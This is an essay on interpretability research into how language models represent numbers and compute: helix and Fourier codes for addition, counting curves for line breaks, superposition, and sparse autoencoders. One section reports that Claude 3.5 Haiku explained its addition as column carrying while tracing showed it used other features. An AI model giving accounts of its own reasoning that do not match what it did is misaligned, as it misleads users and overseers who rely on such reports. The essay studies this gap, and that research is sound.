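If a language model stored numbers as points on curves, it would be easy to build both a neuron that fires for answers between 150 and 180 and a seemingly unrelated one that fires for answers ending in 8. Numbers of similar size would be close together in some directions, and numbers with the same last digit would be close together in others. Researchers have found such curves in several language models and have argued that the models add and compare quantities by moving along them.

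### Rough size and exact remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, gave an early version of this account. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it solved 99.7% of new problems. In their main example, 15 + 93 = 108, they converted the output of each attention and MLP layer to logits. Some layers gave higher logits to all numbers close to 108, while others gave higher logits to all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. For example, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers.

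A Fourier transform separates the model's logits into waves of different periods. For a problem whose answer is 108, a wave that takes 520 numbers to complete a cycle has such a broad peak that it raises the logits of all the numbers near 108 by similar amounts. A wave with a period of 2, which repeats every two numbers, raises 108 above 107 and 109 but raises 8 just as much. When Zhou and colleagues added up the five strongest waves, 108 had the highest total. The long waves don't need to be exact, because the short ones distinguish between neighbouring numbers.

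To test this, the researchers removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the layers' outputs. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The model's mistakes also fit this account. Without the long waves in the MLPs, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short waves in attention, it was off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly computes the remainders. This split can't be strict, though, since removing the short waves from both did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

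The model learned the periodic code from ordinary text, before any special training in addition. The same network trained on sums from random starting weights had no strong short waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached only 54% from a random start, but 100% in all five runs with fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model. Whether this smaller network learned to add in general depended largely on how it represented the numbers.

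### The helix code

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed an explicit formula for the code. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of these, far more than in the study by Nikankin and colleagues, which used numbers up to 300 and a barer prompt. According to the formula, the vector for a number a combines nine ingredients:

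a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line and one circle combine to make an ordinary helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The curve here combines a line with four circles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call it a generalised helix. They chose periods of 2, 5 and 10 for three of the circles because these stood out in a Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations. They included 100 partly because it was also strong and partly because we count in tens.

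For example, a model could add 36 and 59 by turning the point for 36 on each circle by the angle for 59.

| Part of the code | 36 | 59 | Sum | What this fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 36 | 59 | 95 | The rough size |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is divisible by 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, give or take a hundred |

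On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees. Six steps plus nine steps make fifteen, which is one full turn and five steps. In pencil-and-paper addition, we carry that full turn as a 1. The final position on the circle doesn't show the full turn, but no carry step is needed because the line and the circle with period 100 already include the ten it represents.

Suppose that each candidate's score is then the sum of four equally weighted cosines, one from each circle, computed as in the clock algorithm. The answer, 95, scores 4. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score 1.12, but 85 and 105 score 3.81, because they differ from 95 only on the circle with period 100. The number 195 also scores 4, so only the line can distinguish it from 95.

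GPT-J's mistakes look much like this. When it gave a wrong number, that number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Forgetting to carry would also make an answer 10 too low, so Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether these mistakes were more common when the last digits added up to more than ten. They found no significant difference. They attribute the mistakes instead to the last stage of the computation. The model's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers ten away from the answer also get high scores. The logits also slope downwards overall, which gives smaller numbers an advantage.

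They also suggest why a model might use circles instead of a simple line. A straight line fits GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding numbers by their positions on that line gives the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that tiny deviations can produce a wrong answer, while on the shorter circles they are far apart.

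### Testing the helix by patching

A formula with nine terms might fit the activations without describing anything the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore patched the formula's vectors into the model. For example, while the model worked on 20 + 59, they replaced the vector at 20 with the formula's vector for 36 and measured how much the logit of 95 rose.

For comparison, they also patched in the real vector, a version that kept only its nine strongest principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most), and a polynomial with the same number of terms. The table shows the average rise at the best layer of GPT-J for several tasks.

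| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix contains most of the information the model needs. It did better than the components, even though those are computed directly from the data. It also worked for numbers the researchers left out when fitting it, while a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect. Removing the helix's dimensions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector. For multiplication and division, the helix did worse than the components, so the model probably uses other structure for those operations.

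At the equals sign, the helix for the sum also fits well. In GPT-J, a few attention heads in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers to this position. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn that into logits. About 1% of the model's neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

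Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for the two numbers and for their sum, but could not isolate the rotation that would turn the first two into the third. They suspect the model uses the same trigonometric identities as the clock algorithm. But the pizza algorithm combines points on circles in another way, so calling the whole procedure a clock goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The fit at the equals sign was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which they suspect uses additional methods. GPT-J's encoding of numbers jumps at 100, so the formula may not carry over to three-digit numbers.

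### Curves that a model has but does not use

The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B fill part of this gap by showing how groups of neurons write the sum to each circle. Feucht and colleagues also ran an experiment close to rotating a point on a circle and checking how the answer changes. They found the circles using plain addition problems, then changed the angles while the model worked on questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", for example, changing the angles from those for 7 to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. These changes generally shifted the answer in the intended direction, which is good evidence that the model uses the circles. However, the researchers had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original, so the circles they changed may be only part of what later layers use.

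Llama also stores the months themselves on a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 and converting the sum to a month, not by going halfway round the circle. The circle is present at the word "August", but at the end of the question it appears only around layers 22 to 25, after layer 18 has added the numbers. For many questions that the model got wrong, patching showed that it had computed the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, and then failed to convert it to a month.

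Periodic patterns can also mislead in a simpler way. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as the GPT-2 study, compared number embeddings from many kinds of network. It found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in all of them, and even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text. It then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is the maximum, the probe scored 85 for remainders modulo 10 with a transformer's embeddings. It scored at chance with those of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text through a running memory, even though the LSTM's peak at period 10 was larger.

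A Fourier peak only requires the average positions of numbers ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on to differ, so the groups can still overlap if the numbers within each are widely scattered. Fu and colleagues list their own earlier work and the modular addition study by Nanda and colleagues among the studies that inferred too much from peaks. But both studies also removed waves and measured how much worse the model performed, so the criticism applies mainly to research that stops at the Fourier transform.

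### Two paths to 95

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older, smaller Claude model, computes the same sum, 36 + 59. They used features, which are directions in the model's activations that each respond to a recognisable property of the input. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* describes how to link features into a graph that shows which ones contribute to an answer.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. As in the helix code, no carrying is needed, because the rough estimate comes from the full numbers. The estimate only has to be within about 5 of the right answer.

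The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. For example, it helped predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. The graph describes a substitute model that replaces the MLPs with more interpretable parts trained to imitate them. Such experiments are important because the substitute could differ from the original.

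### A method the model reported but did not use

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. The model had not used the method it described, which is the classical procedure taught in school.

The researchers think this happens because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people usually work column by column. It learned to add because correct sums improved its predictions, and nothing in training made its explanation match its calculation.

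A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence that it uses symbols internally. Someone who saw only the conversation would have concluded that the model adds digits by column. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument does not depend on such reports, but the example shows that a system can state a rule and give answers that agree with it without following the rule.

The model may still be able to carry. If it had written out the digits and the carried 1 before answering, each written digit would have become part of the input for the next step. The calculation would then have gone through written symbols, and a description in terms of columns might well have been true of it. The model's explanation was also correct arithmetic, with 6 + 9 = 15 and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. Some mechanism applied the column method to these digits, and the researchers did not trace it. A defender of the classical view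 could reasonably look for symbol structure there.

### Carries as positions on a curve

With longer numbers, a model that writes its answer from left to right can't avoid the problem of carrying, because each digit depends on columns to its right. *The Shape of Addition* studied this in Qwen3-4B, which had to add three ten-digit numbers. A smaller example is 123 + 392 + 136. The tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. For the hundreds column, the study defines a "carry potential" of

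14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The whole part, 1, is carried, so the first digit of the answer is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the sum is 651.

Activations for columns with the same digit sum lay along a curve, and the carry potential increased smoothly along it. As the potential passes a whole number, the output should move to the next digit. Errors clustered near these thresholds, where a little noise can change the output to a neighbouring digit. A column procedure carries exactly 0, 1 or 2 from one column to the next, whereas the carry potential combines all the columns to the right before it becomes a whole number. The evidence comes mainly from probes and two-dimensional maps of the last layer, so it is less certain that the model computes its answer this way.

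The format of the problem can change what a network learns. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) examined a small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The network stored the carry for the next digit at the positions of the spaces, and the carry values formed a ring. According to the study, this does not conflict with the findings in large language models, whose training text never forced them to carry systematically. A network can evidently represent an intermediate quantity of a classical procedure as a position on a curve.

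### Counting characters to break a line

The clearest case of computing with curves is predicting line breaks, rather than solving arithmetic problems. Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have a fixed line width, and a line ends where the next word would not fit. To predict these breaks, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. Its input is a sequence of tokens that doesn't include their lengths.

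Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, the lines are 50 characters wide, the current line has 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", takes up ten, counting its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line.

They averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages formed a long twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. Removing these dimensions from an early layer significantly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the one for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they made the swap only within the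 six dimensions.

To compare the count with the line width, the model uses attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. The width of earlier lines is also stored as a point on a curve, at the line breaks. A boundary head turns one curve relative to the other before comparing them. If both curves were simple circles, its score would be

cos(θ(k − i − r))

where k is the line width, i is the character count, θ is the angle per character and r is the amount by which the head shifts one curve. The score is highest when exactly r characters remain. It has the same form as the clock's score for a candidate answer, and it depends only on the difference between width and count, so 42 characters out of 50 and 62 out of 70 get the same score. The real curves are more complicated than circles, but the heads do align each count with slightly larger widths across the whole range.

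This would not work if the counts lay on a straight line. Attention compares vectors by their dot product, which for two points on a line is the product of their distances from zero. That product grows with both numbers, so it has no peak where the line of text is nearly full.

A single head tracks the number of characters remaining only roughly; one boundary head, for instance, responds about equally when 5 remain and when 17 do. The model therefore uses several heads with different shifts, and their combined output distinguishes all the values in the relevant range. The model represents the length of the next word in directions almost perpendicular to those for the characters remaining, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it does not. A boundary of this kind, computed from averages, predicted line breaks in real text fairly well, with a score of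 0.91 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The count is an estimate. Several heads in the first layer multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by an average length of about four characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the result. A probe on the activations at that point was typically off by about five characters.

Gurnee and colleagues used this account to design an illusion. In records of changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" can mark where counting should restart. When the researchers inserted them into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, the counting heads attended to them as well as to the earlier line break, and the model no longer confidently predicted a new line. Most of 180 other two-character insertions had only a moderate effect, and most of those with a large effect were also code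 symbols. This is good evidence for the account of the heads, but it doesn't distinguish a curve from a classical counter, since a program with a rule to restart at "@@" would make the same mistake.

Later work has studied line breaking in other networks. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines at a fixed width. The counting curve formed fairly suddenly, at the same time as the model's predictions became accurate. Removing the dimensions that represent the count had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve took shape. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, studied openly available models, including Llama3.1-8B and Pythia-410m, and found that size alone does not determine how well a model breaks lines.

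### Heuristics and curves as two descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues started with features and found the curve later. Ten features respond to different but overlapping ranges of the character count, so at a count of 50, the features for 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 are both active. We can describe the model's estimate by listing which features are active and how strongly, or by giving a position on the curve, and the two descriptions largely agree. Features are easier to find with automatic methods, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that describing the model with them breaks a simple computation into many small pieces. For example, the boundary heads would appear as a large table of connections between count features and width features, although a single twist describes all of those connections.

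Heuristic neurons in arithmetic can be described in the same way. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 covers a stretch of the line, and a neuron for answers ending in 8 covers a small arc of the circle with period 10. In GPT-J, the inputs to the most important neurons mostly varied with the helix's periods. For addition, the bag of heuristics and the helix seem to be mostly the same mechanism described at different levels of detail. The helix explains why there are so many neurons for ranges and last digits and why they fit together, which the list of heuristics does not.

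The helix and heuristics accounts still conflict in places. Nikankin and colleagues found a subtraction neuron in Llama3-8B that responds to answers divisible by 8, which is not one of the helix's periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark also note that some of the neurons reported for Llama look unlike any they found in GPT-J, so the two models may work differently. For multiplication and division, nobody has shown that a curve underlies the heuristics, and the helix's poor results on those operations give some reason to doubt it.

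### Whether the circles are constituents

The states in all these cases represent something, and interventions show that the model uses them. It is harder to say whether they have constituents. In the network that adds modulo 113, every circle identifies the whole number, so no circle stands for a part of it. Each of the helix's shorter circles, however, gives only partial information about the number. The point for "ends in 5", for example, is the same for 5, 35 and 95. It has its own meaning and is present in the vector whenever the model represents one of these numbers. It can also be combined with different sizes, as when the Anthropic researchers changed 1995 to 1998 by replacing only the feature for the last digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe ordinary decimal digits as a helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on.

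Like the digit codes in Llama, the circles lack an important property of written digits, because the helix has no symbol for 5 that could move from the ones to the tens. The tens digit has no circle of its own, and we have to work it out from the circle with period 100, which also determines the last digit. So although a defender of the classical view could take the circles as a sign of digits inside the model, "ends in 5" is closer to one of the microfeatures of CUP than to a constituent.

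The character count is a simpler case. The vector for 42 has no parts corresponding to the symbols "4" and "2", and the overlapping range features are not parts that the model could rearrange. But the boundary heads use the same rotation for every combination of count and width, so a model that can tell when a 50-character line is nearly full can do the same for a 70-character line. The shared geometry explains this small cluster of related abilities without constituents. Count and width have different roles, but fixed wiring keeps them apart, and the task never requires the network to nest one comparison inside another.

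*Assign and Add* (2026) suggests how such a procedure could coexist with something more like symbol processing. It trained a small transformer on modular addition, with the numbers given either directly or as variables. Attention fetched the values, and the same MLP added them in both cases, using neurons with periodic inputs like those in the clock. Looking up a variable's value is a typical operation in a classical system, but here the MLP then added the retrieved value as a combination of waves.

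## Many features stored and combined in few neurons

The model that predicts line breaks stores the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so neither disturbs the other. But a layer of 1,000 neurons has only 1,000 perpendicular directions. Language seems to need far more features than that, since a feature may be as specific as a reference to one famous person. Superposition gets around this limit by giving features overlapping directions, which causes some confusion between them. If networks also compute on these overlapping codes, their procedures may differ from anything a designer of a symbol system would write.

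### The toy model of 2022

Researchers had long known that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and some suspected overlapping directions as the cause. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do learn such codes. Their toy network squeezes a list of n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore the list:

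h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each feature in the list x is usually zero and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction for feature i. To read that feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ, adds an offset bᵢ and replaces a negative result with zero. Training reduces the squared error of the restored list, weighting errors on some features more heavily than others.

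When a single feature is fully active, the loss has two parts:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − max(0, |Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ max(0, Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first part shrinks when the network represents a feature well. The second part, called interference, grows when one active feature makes another seem active. In a network that keeps negative values, every overlap between two directions adds to the loss, so storing more than m features never lowers the total loss. Replacing negative values with zero makes negative overlaps harmless when only one feature is active, and a negative offset does the same for small positive overlaps.

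The simplest case is a single number that stores two features, one as +1 and the other as −1. If only the first is active, the readouts are 1 and −1, and the network sets the −1 to zero. If both are active, they cancel and both readouts are zero, as if neither feature were active. This is useful only if the two features rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues therefore varied the sparsity of the features, which is the probability that a feature is zero. One network had five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon. Larger networks, with 20 features in 5 dimensions and 80 in 20, also stored more features as sparsity rose, and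 the less important ones were the first to share dimensions.

For two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of each possible arrangement and found that the best one changes abruptly as sparsity or importance varies. Trained networks switched arrangements at roughly the same points. When 400 equally important features shared 30 dimensions, they separated into small groups that formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The researchers suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model and were unsure how much of it would carry over to real networks.

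### Errors in the pentagon

Suppose the pentagon's five directions have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring features then have a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and features that are not neighbours have a dot product of cos 144° ≈ −0.81. An offset of −0.31 removes the interference between neighbours. The table gives the readouts before and after the network applies this offset and replaces negative values with zero.

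| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only, before | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 only, after | **0.69** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2, before | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 2, after | **1** | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3, before | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3, after | 0 | **0.31** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a single feature is active, the network outputs only that feature, though weakened, and it recovers two active neighbours perfectly. But when features 1 and 3 are active, it outputs only feature 2, which is absent. A better readout would not help, because the directions for 1 and 3 add up to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly towards 2. The stored state is therefore identical to that of feature 2 at 62% strength.

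This matters less when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the five features is independently active one time in ten, two features that are not neighbours will be the only active ones about 3.6% of the time. If each is active one time in a hundred, this falls to about 0.05%. The network can store five features in the space of two because the inputs it would confuse are rare.

The number of directions that are almost perpendicular, within some fixed tolerance, can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network with many dimensions can therefore store many more features than it has neurons, with only slight interference between any two. Elhage and colleagues concluded that a network with superposition may be noisily simulating a larger network in which every feature has its own neuron.

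### Computing all pairs at once

Stored features are only useful if the network can compute with them. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks could compute absolute values in superposition, but their toy model otherwise involved almost no computation. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues studied a harder task, the universal AND. The network receives m on-or-off features, with at most s of them on at once, and has to compute for every pair whether both are on. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs.

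The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. The neuron adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, so its output is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features. Its output is

max(0, number of active features in its subset − 1)

so it fires whenever at least two features in the subset are on. To find out whether A and B are both on, a later layer averages the outputs of all the neurons that have both A and B in their subsets.

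Suppose there are 20 such neurons. If A and B are on, each of the 20 outputs at least 1, so their average is at least 1. If A and C are on but B is off, only those of the 20 that also take C as input fire. If only one does, the average is 0.05, which is small enough to treat as zero. Every neuron helps compute the ANDs of many pairs, and no single neuron is enough to determine any of them.

Hänni and colleagues count a result as computed only if the readout is within a small error ε of the right answer, 0 or 1, on every allowed input. This test is stricter than the usual linear probe, which only has to separate the "on" cases from the "off" cases with a boundary. Some "on" cases may lie so close to that boundary that the next layer cannot combine the feature with another one. The next layer can combine features that pass the stricter test.

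If each input has its own neuron, the number of neurons the construction needs grows only as a power of log m, divided by ε². If the inputs are themselves in superposition, about √m/ε² neurons are enough, ignoring powers of log m. The paper's abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3), which matches a separate result that a network of width d, with extra layers to correct errors, can imitate a deep circuit of width about d^1.5 as long as few of the circuit's signals are on at any time.

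These results describe how the number of neurons grows with the number of features, and they may be of little use for networks of realistic size. One step of the proof uses a factor of (log m)⁸. For m = 1,000 features, that factor alone is over five million with natural logarithms, about ten times the number of neurons in the obvious solution. The proof can't guarantee success with fewer neurons, though fewer might be enough.

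Hänni and colleagues also proved that, for a wide enough layer with random weights, there almost certainly exist readout weights that recover all the ANDs. They take this as a sign that real networks could easily learn such circuits. But the result also means that a researcher who reads an AND from a trained network's activations may have found something that was there before training.

### Limits on computation in superposition

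Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. Their argument is easiest to follow for a network that reorders its input features. Five features can be arranged in 120 orders. For one design to produce any of these orders depending on its weights, the weights must have at least 120 different settings, which takes 7 bits, since 2⁷ = 128. For m′ features, the number of bits is about m′ log m′. A layer of n neurons with n inputs has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least about √(m′ log m′).

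The same bound applies to a design that can compute any chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs, even if the network is allowed to make occasional errors. Apart from the step from bits to neurons, the bound doesn't depend on what the neurons do to their inputs or how they are connected. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to the bound and makes no errors. The table compares these results, leaving out constant factors.

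| Task | Neurons | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Store m features | About log m can be enough | Few features are on at once |
| Compute all ANDs of m features | (log m)⁸/ε² are enough | At most a fixed number on at once, inputs not in superposition, error below ε, readout weights not counted |
| Compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs | At least √(m′ log m′) | One design for every list, fixed number of bits per weight |
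| Compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs | √m′ log m′ are enough | At most a fixed number on at once, inputs and outputs in superposition, no errors |

For a million features, these formulas give about 20 neurons for storage and at least 4,500 for computation. The constant factors they leave out could change both numbers considerably, but not the difference in how fast they grow. A layer of n neurons may be able to store exponentially many features, but it can compute at most about n²/log n.

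The second row is consistent with the limit in the third because the network of Hänni and colleagues always computes the same complete set of ANDs, and later weights pick out the ones that matter. Adler and Shavit count the information needed to pick them out.

Sparsity remains essential. In Adler and Shavit's construction, allowing v features to be on at once multiplies the resources required by about v2ᵛ log m. The v2ᵛ term alone is 24 for three active features and 10,240 for ten. With no limit on active features, even slight superposition in a single layer that computes pairwise ANDs would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a widely used assumption about how fast certain search problems can be solved.

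### The circuit that training found

Both papers prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the universal AND, typically with 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of inputs. The networks learned the task, but their circuit was unlike the theoretical ones. In the construction of Hänni and colleagues, each neuron ignores most inputs, whereas in the trained networks every neuron had a substantial weight for every input and contributed to every output.

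Each neuron's weights took only two values, roughly 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no apparent pattern to which inputs got which value. For any two inputs, this sorts the neurons into four classes. The table shows the output of each class with an offset of 0.05, ignoring the other 98 inputs.

| Inputs on | A: both weights positive | B1: only the first positive | B2: only the second positive | C: both negative | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) |
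|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is exactly AND. Other combinations of the same four classes give other functions. For example, (B1 + B2 − 2C)/0.15 is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is on. A later layer can therefore compute AND or one of these other functions from the same neurons.

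A third active input adds noise because it raises some neurons and lowers others. A network of 1,000 neurons has on average about 560 in class A and 60 in class C, so the noise largely averages out. Newgas estimates that the variance of the noise grows with the square of the number of active inputs and shrinks in proportion to the number of neurons. This would explain why training tends to produce the dense circuit when few inputs are active. Even networks with enough neurons to dedicate one to each pair of inputs spread every AND over all their neurons.

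When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were on, the circuit tended to fail in networks with few neurons, which output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs instead of their AND.

Newgas tested only part of the theory. The inputs and outputs were not in superposition, and the network had as many readout weights as it needed, so only neurons were scarce. Adler and Shavit mention a later study in which small trained networks did develop one of the techniques Adler and Shavit describe, which routes inputs through separate overlapping channels. The circuit a network learns probably depends on which resources are scarce.

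### Storage format or part of the algorithm

A defender of the classical view can reply that superposition is a way of storing features, and that Fodor and Pylyshyn had already pointed out that a code spread over many units may have the same structure as one that isn't. A program that edits photographs follows the same procedure whether or not they are compressed on the disk. Elhage and colleagues come close to this view when they describe the small network as simulating a larger one. The larger network would then be the real description of what happens, and superposition would be its implementation.

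The pentagon network's errors are one reason to doubt that superposition is only implementation. If it were, the larger network, with a separate neuron for each of the five features, would fully describe the smaller one. But when features 1 and 3 are active, the pentagon network always reports feature 2, whereas five separate neurons would report 1 and 3. These errors depend on which features are active and can be predicted only from the angles between the features, unlike the errors of a faulty memory chip, which have nothing to do with the meaning of what it stores.

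This argument has limited force. Classical theorists have always attributed some errors to limits on performance, as when people lose track of a very long sentence that their grammar allows. They can treat interference the same way, especially since training pushes the confusion onto combinations that rarely occur. Errors that follow the geometry are good evidence of how a network stores its features, but a psychologist can study them without changing the theory of what the network computes.

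The overlapping code's effect on how easily functions can be computed is harder to set aside. It makes some functions easy, such as all pairwise ANDs of a few active features, and others hard, such as anything that needs many features at once. The photograph editor unpacks the file before working on it, but in the circuits of Hänni and colleagues and of Newgas, the neurons that compute the ANDs never hold them one by one, and the same averaging removes the noise and separates one AND from another. Written numerals are therefore a fairer comparison than compressed photographs. Column addition works because a digit's place fixes its value, and it would not work on Roman numerals. We count the notation as part of that algorithm, and by the same standard the overlapping code is part of the algorithms in these circuits.

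But the numerals represent numbers, while the neurons here probably don't represent anything. One is active when at least two features in an arbitrary collection are on, and another computes a weighted sum of 100 unrelated inputs. Fodor and Pylyshyn's criterion for a cognitive level is that its states encode properties of the world. The features and their ANDs meet this criterion, but the states in between hardly do. The classical reply seems right about storage, and defensible about computation if one accepts the criterion. There is an algorithm at the level of neurons, but it lies below the level at which the dilemma applies.

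Even if superposition is implementation, what it implements is a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of gates such as AND and OR, and not a symbol system. Engineers can build a classical computer from such gates, but a circuit is not classical just because its gates compute logical functions. The gate for "A and B" contains neither of its inputs as a part, like the node labelled "A&B" in the 1988 paper. The second horn of the dilemma therefore doesn't apply, but an account based on the circuit still has to explain systematicity.

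On this point, the universal AND does somewhat better than Fodor and Pylyshyn's network. A designer who adds one gate at a time can include "A and B" and leave out "A and C". In the layer described by Hänni and colleagues, the same random connections serve every pair, so if any pair is available, all of them are. This gives a reason why a network that can represent one combination can also represent related ones, which a list of nodes does not. However, a later layer still needs separate readout weights for each pair, and it could learn them for one pair and not for another. AND also ignores order, and a sum of features cannot record who did what to whom. Rotation needed no separate weights for each pair of numbers, so it remains the better example of a general rule without constituents.

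### Sparse autoencoders

The toy networks have known features, because the researchers chose them. In a language model the features have to be discovered, and the main tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

f = max(0, Ea + c)

a ≈ Df

Here a is the model's activation vector, and f has many more entries than a. E, c and D are learned. Training rewards an accurate copy of a and penalises nonzero entries in f. If the model stores sparse features as overlapping directions, the columns of D should come to match those directions, and researchers can work out what each feature means from the texts in which it is active.

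The best-known result comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. According to Adler and Shavit, researchers identified about twelve million interpretable features in it, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to images and to text in several languages. The researchers thought the full number was likely orders of magnitude larger. This fits the superposition hypothesis, which predicts far more features than neurons, but the autoencoder is built to find a large dictionary of sparse directions and will return one whether or not the hypothesis is true.

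Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, noted how much these dictionaries leave out. When researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy, the model predicts text less well. Bushnaq estimated that it usually did no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit requires several autoencoders.

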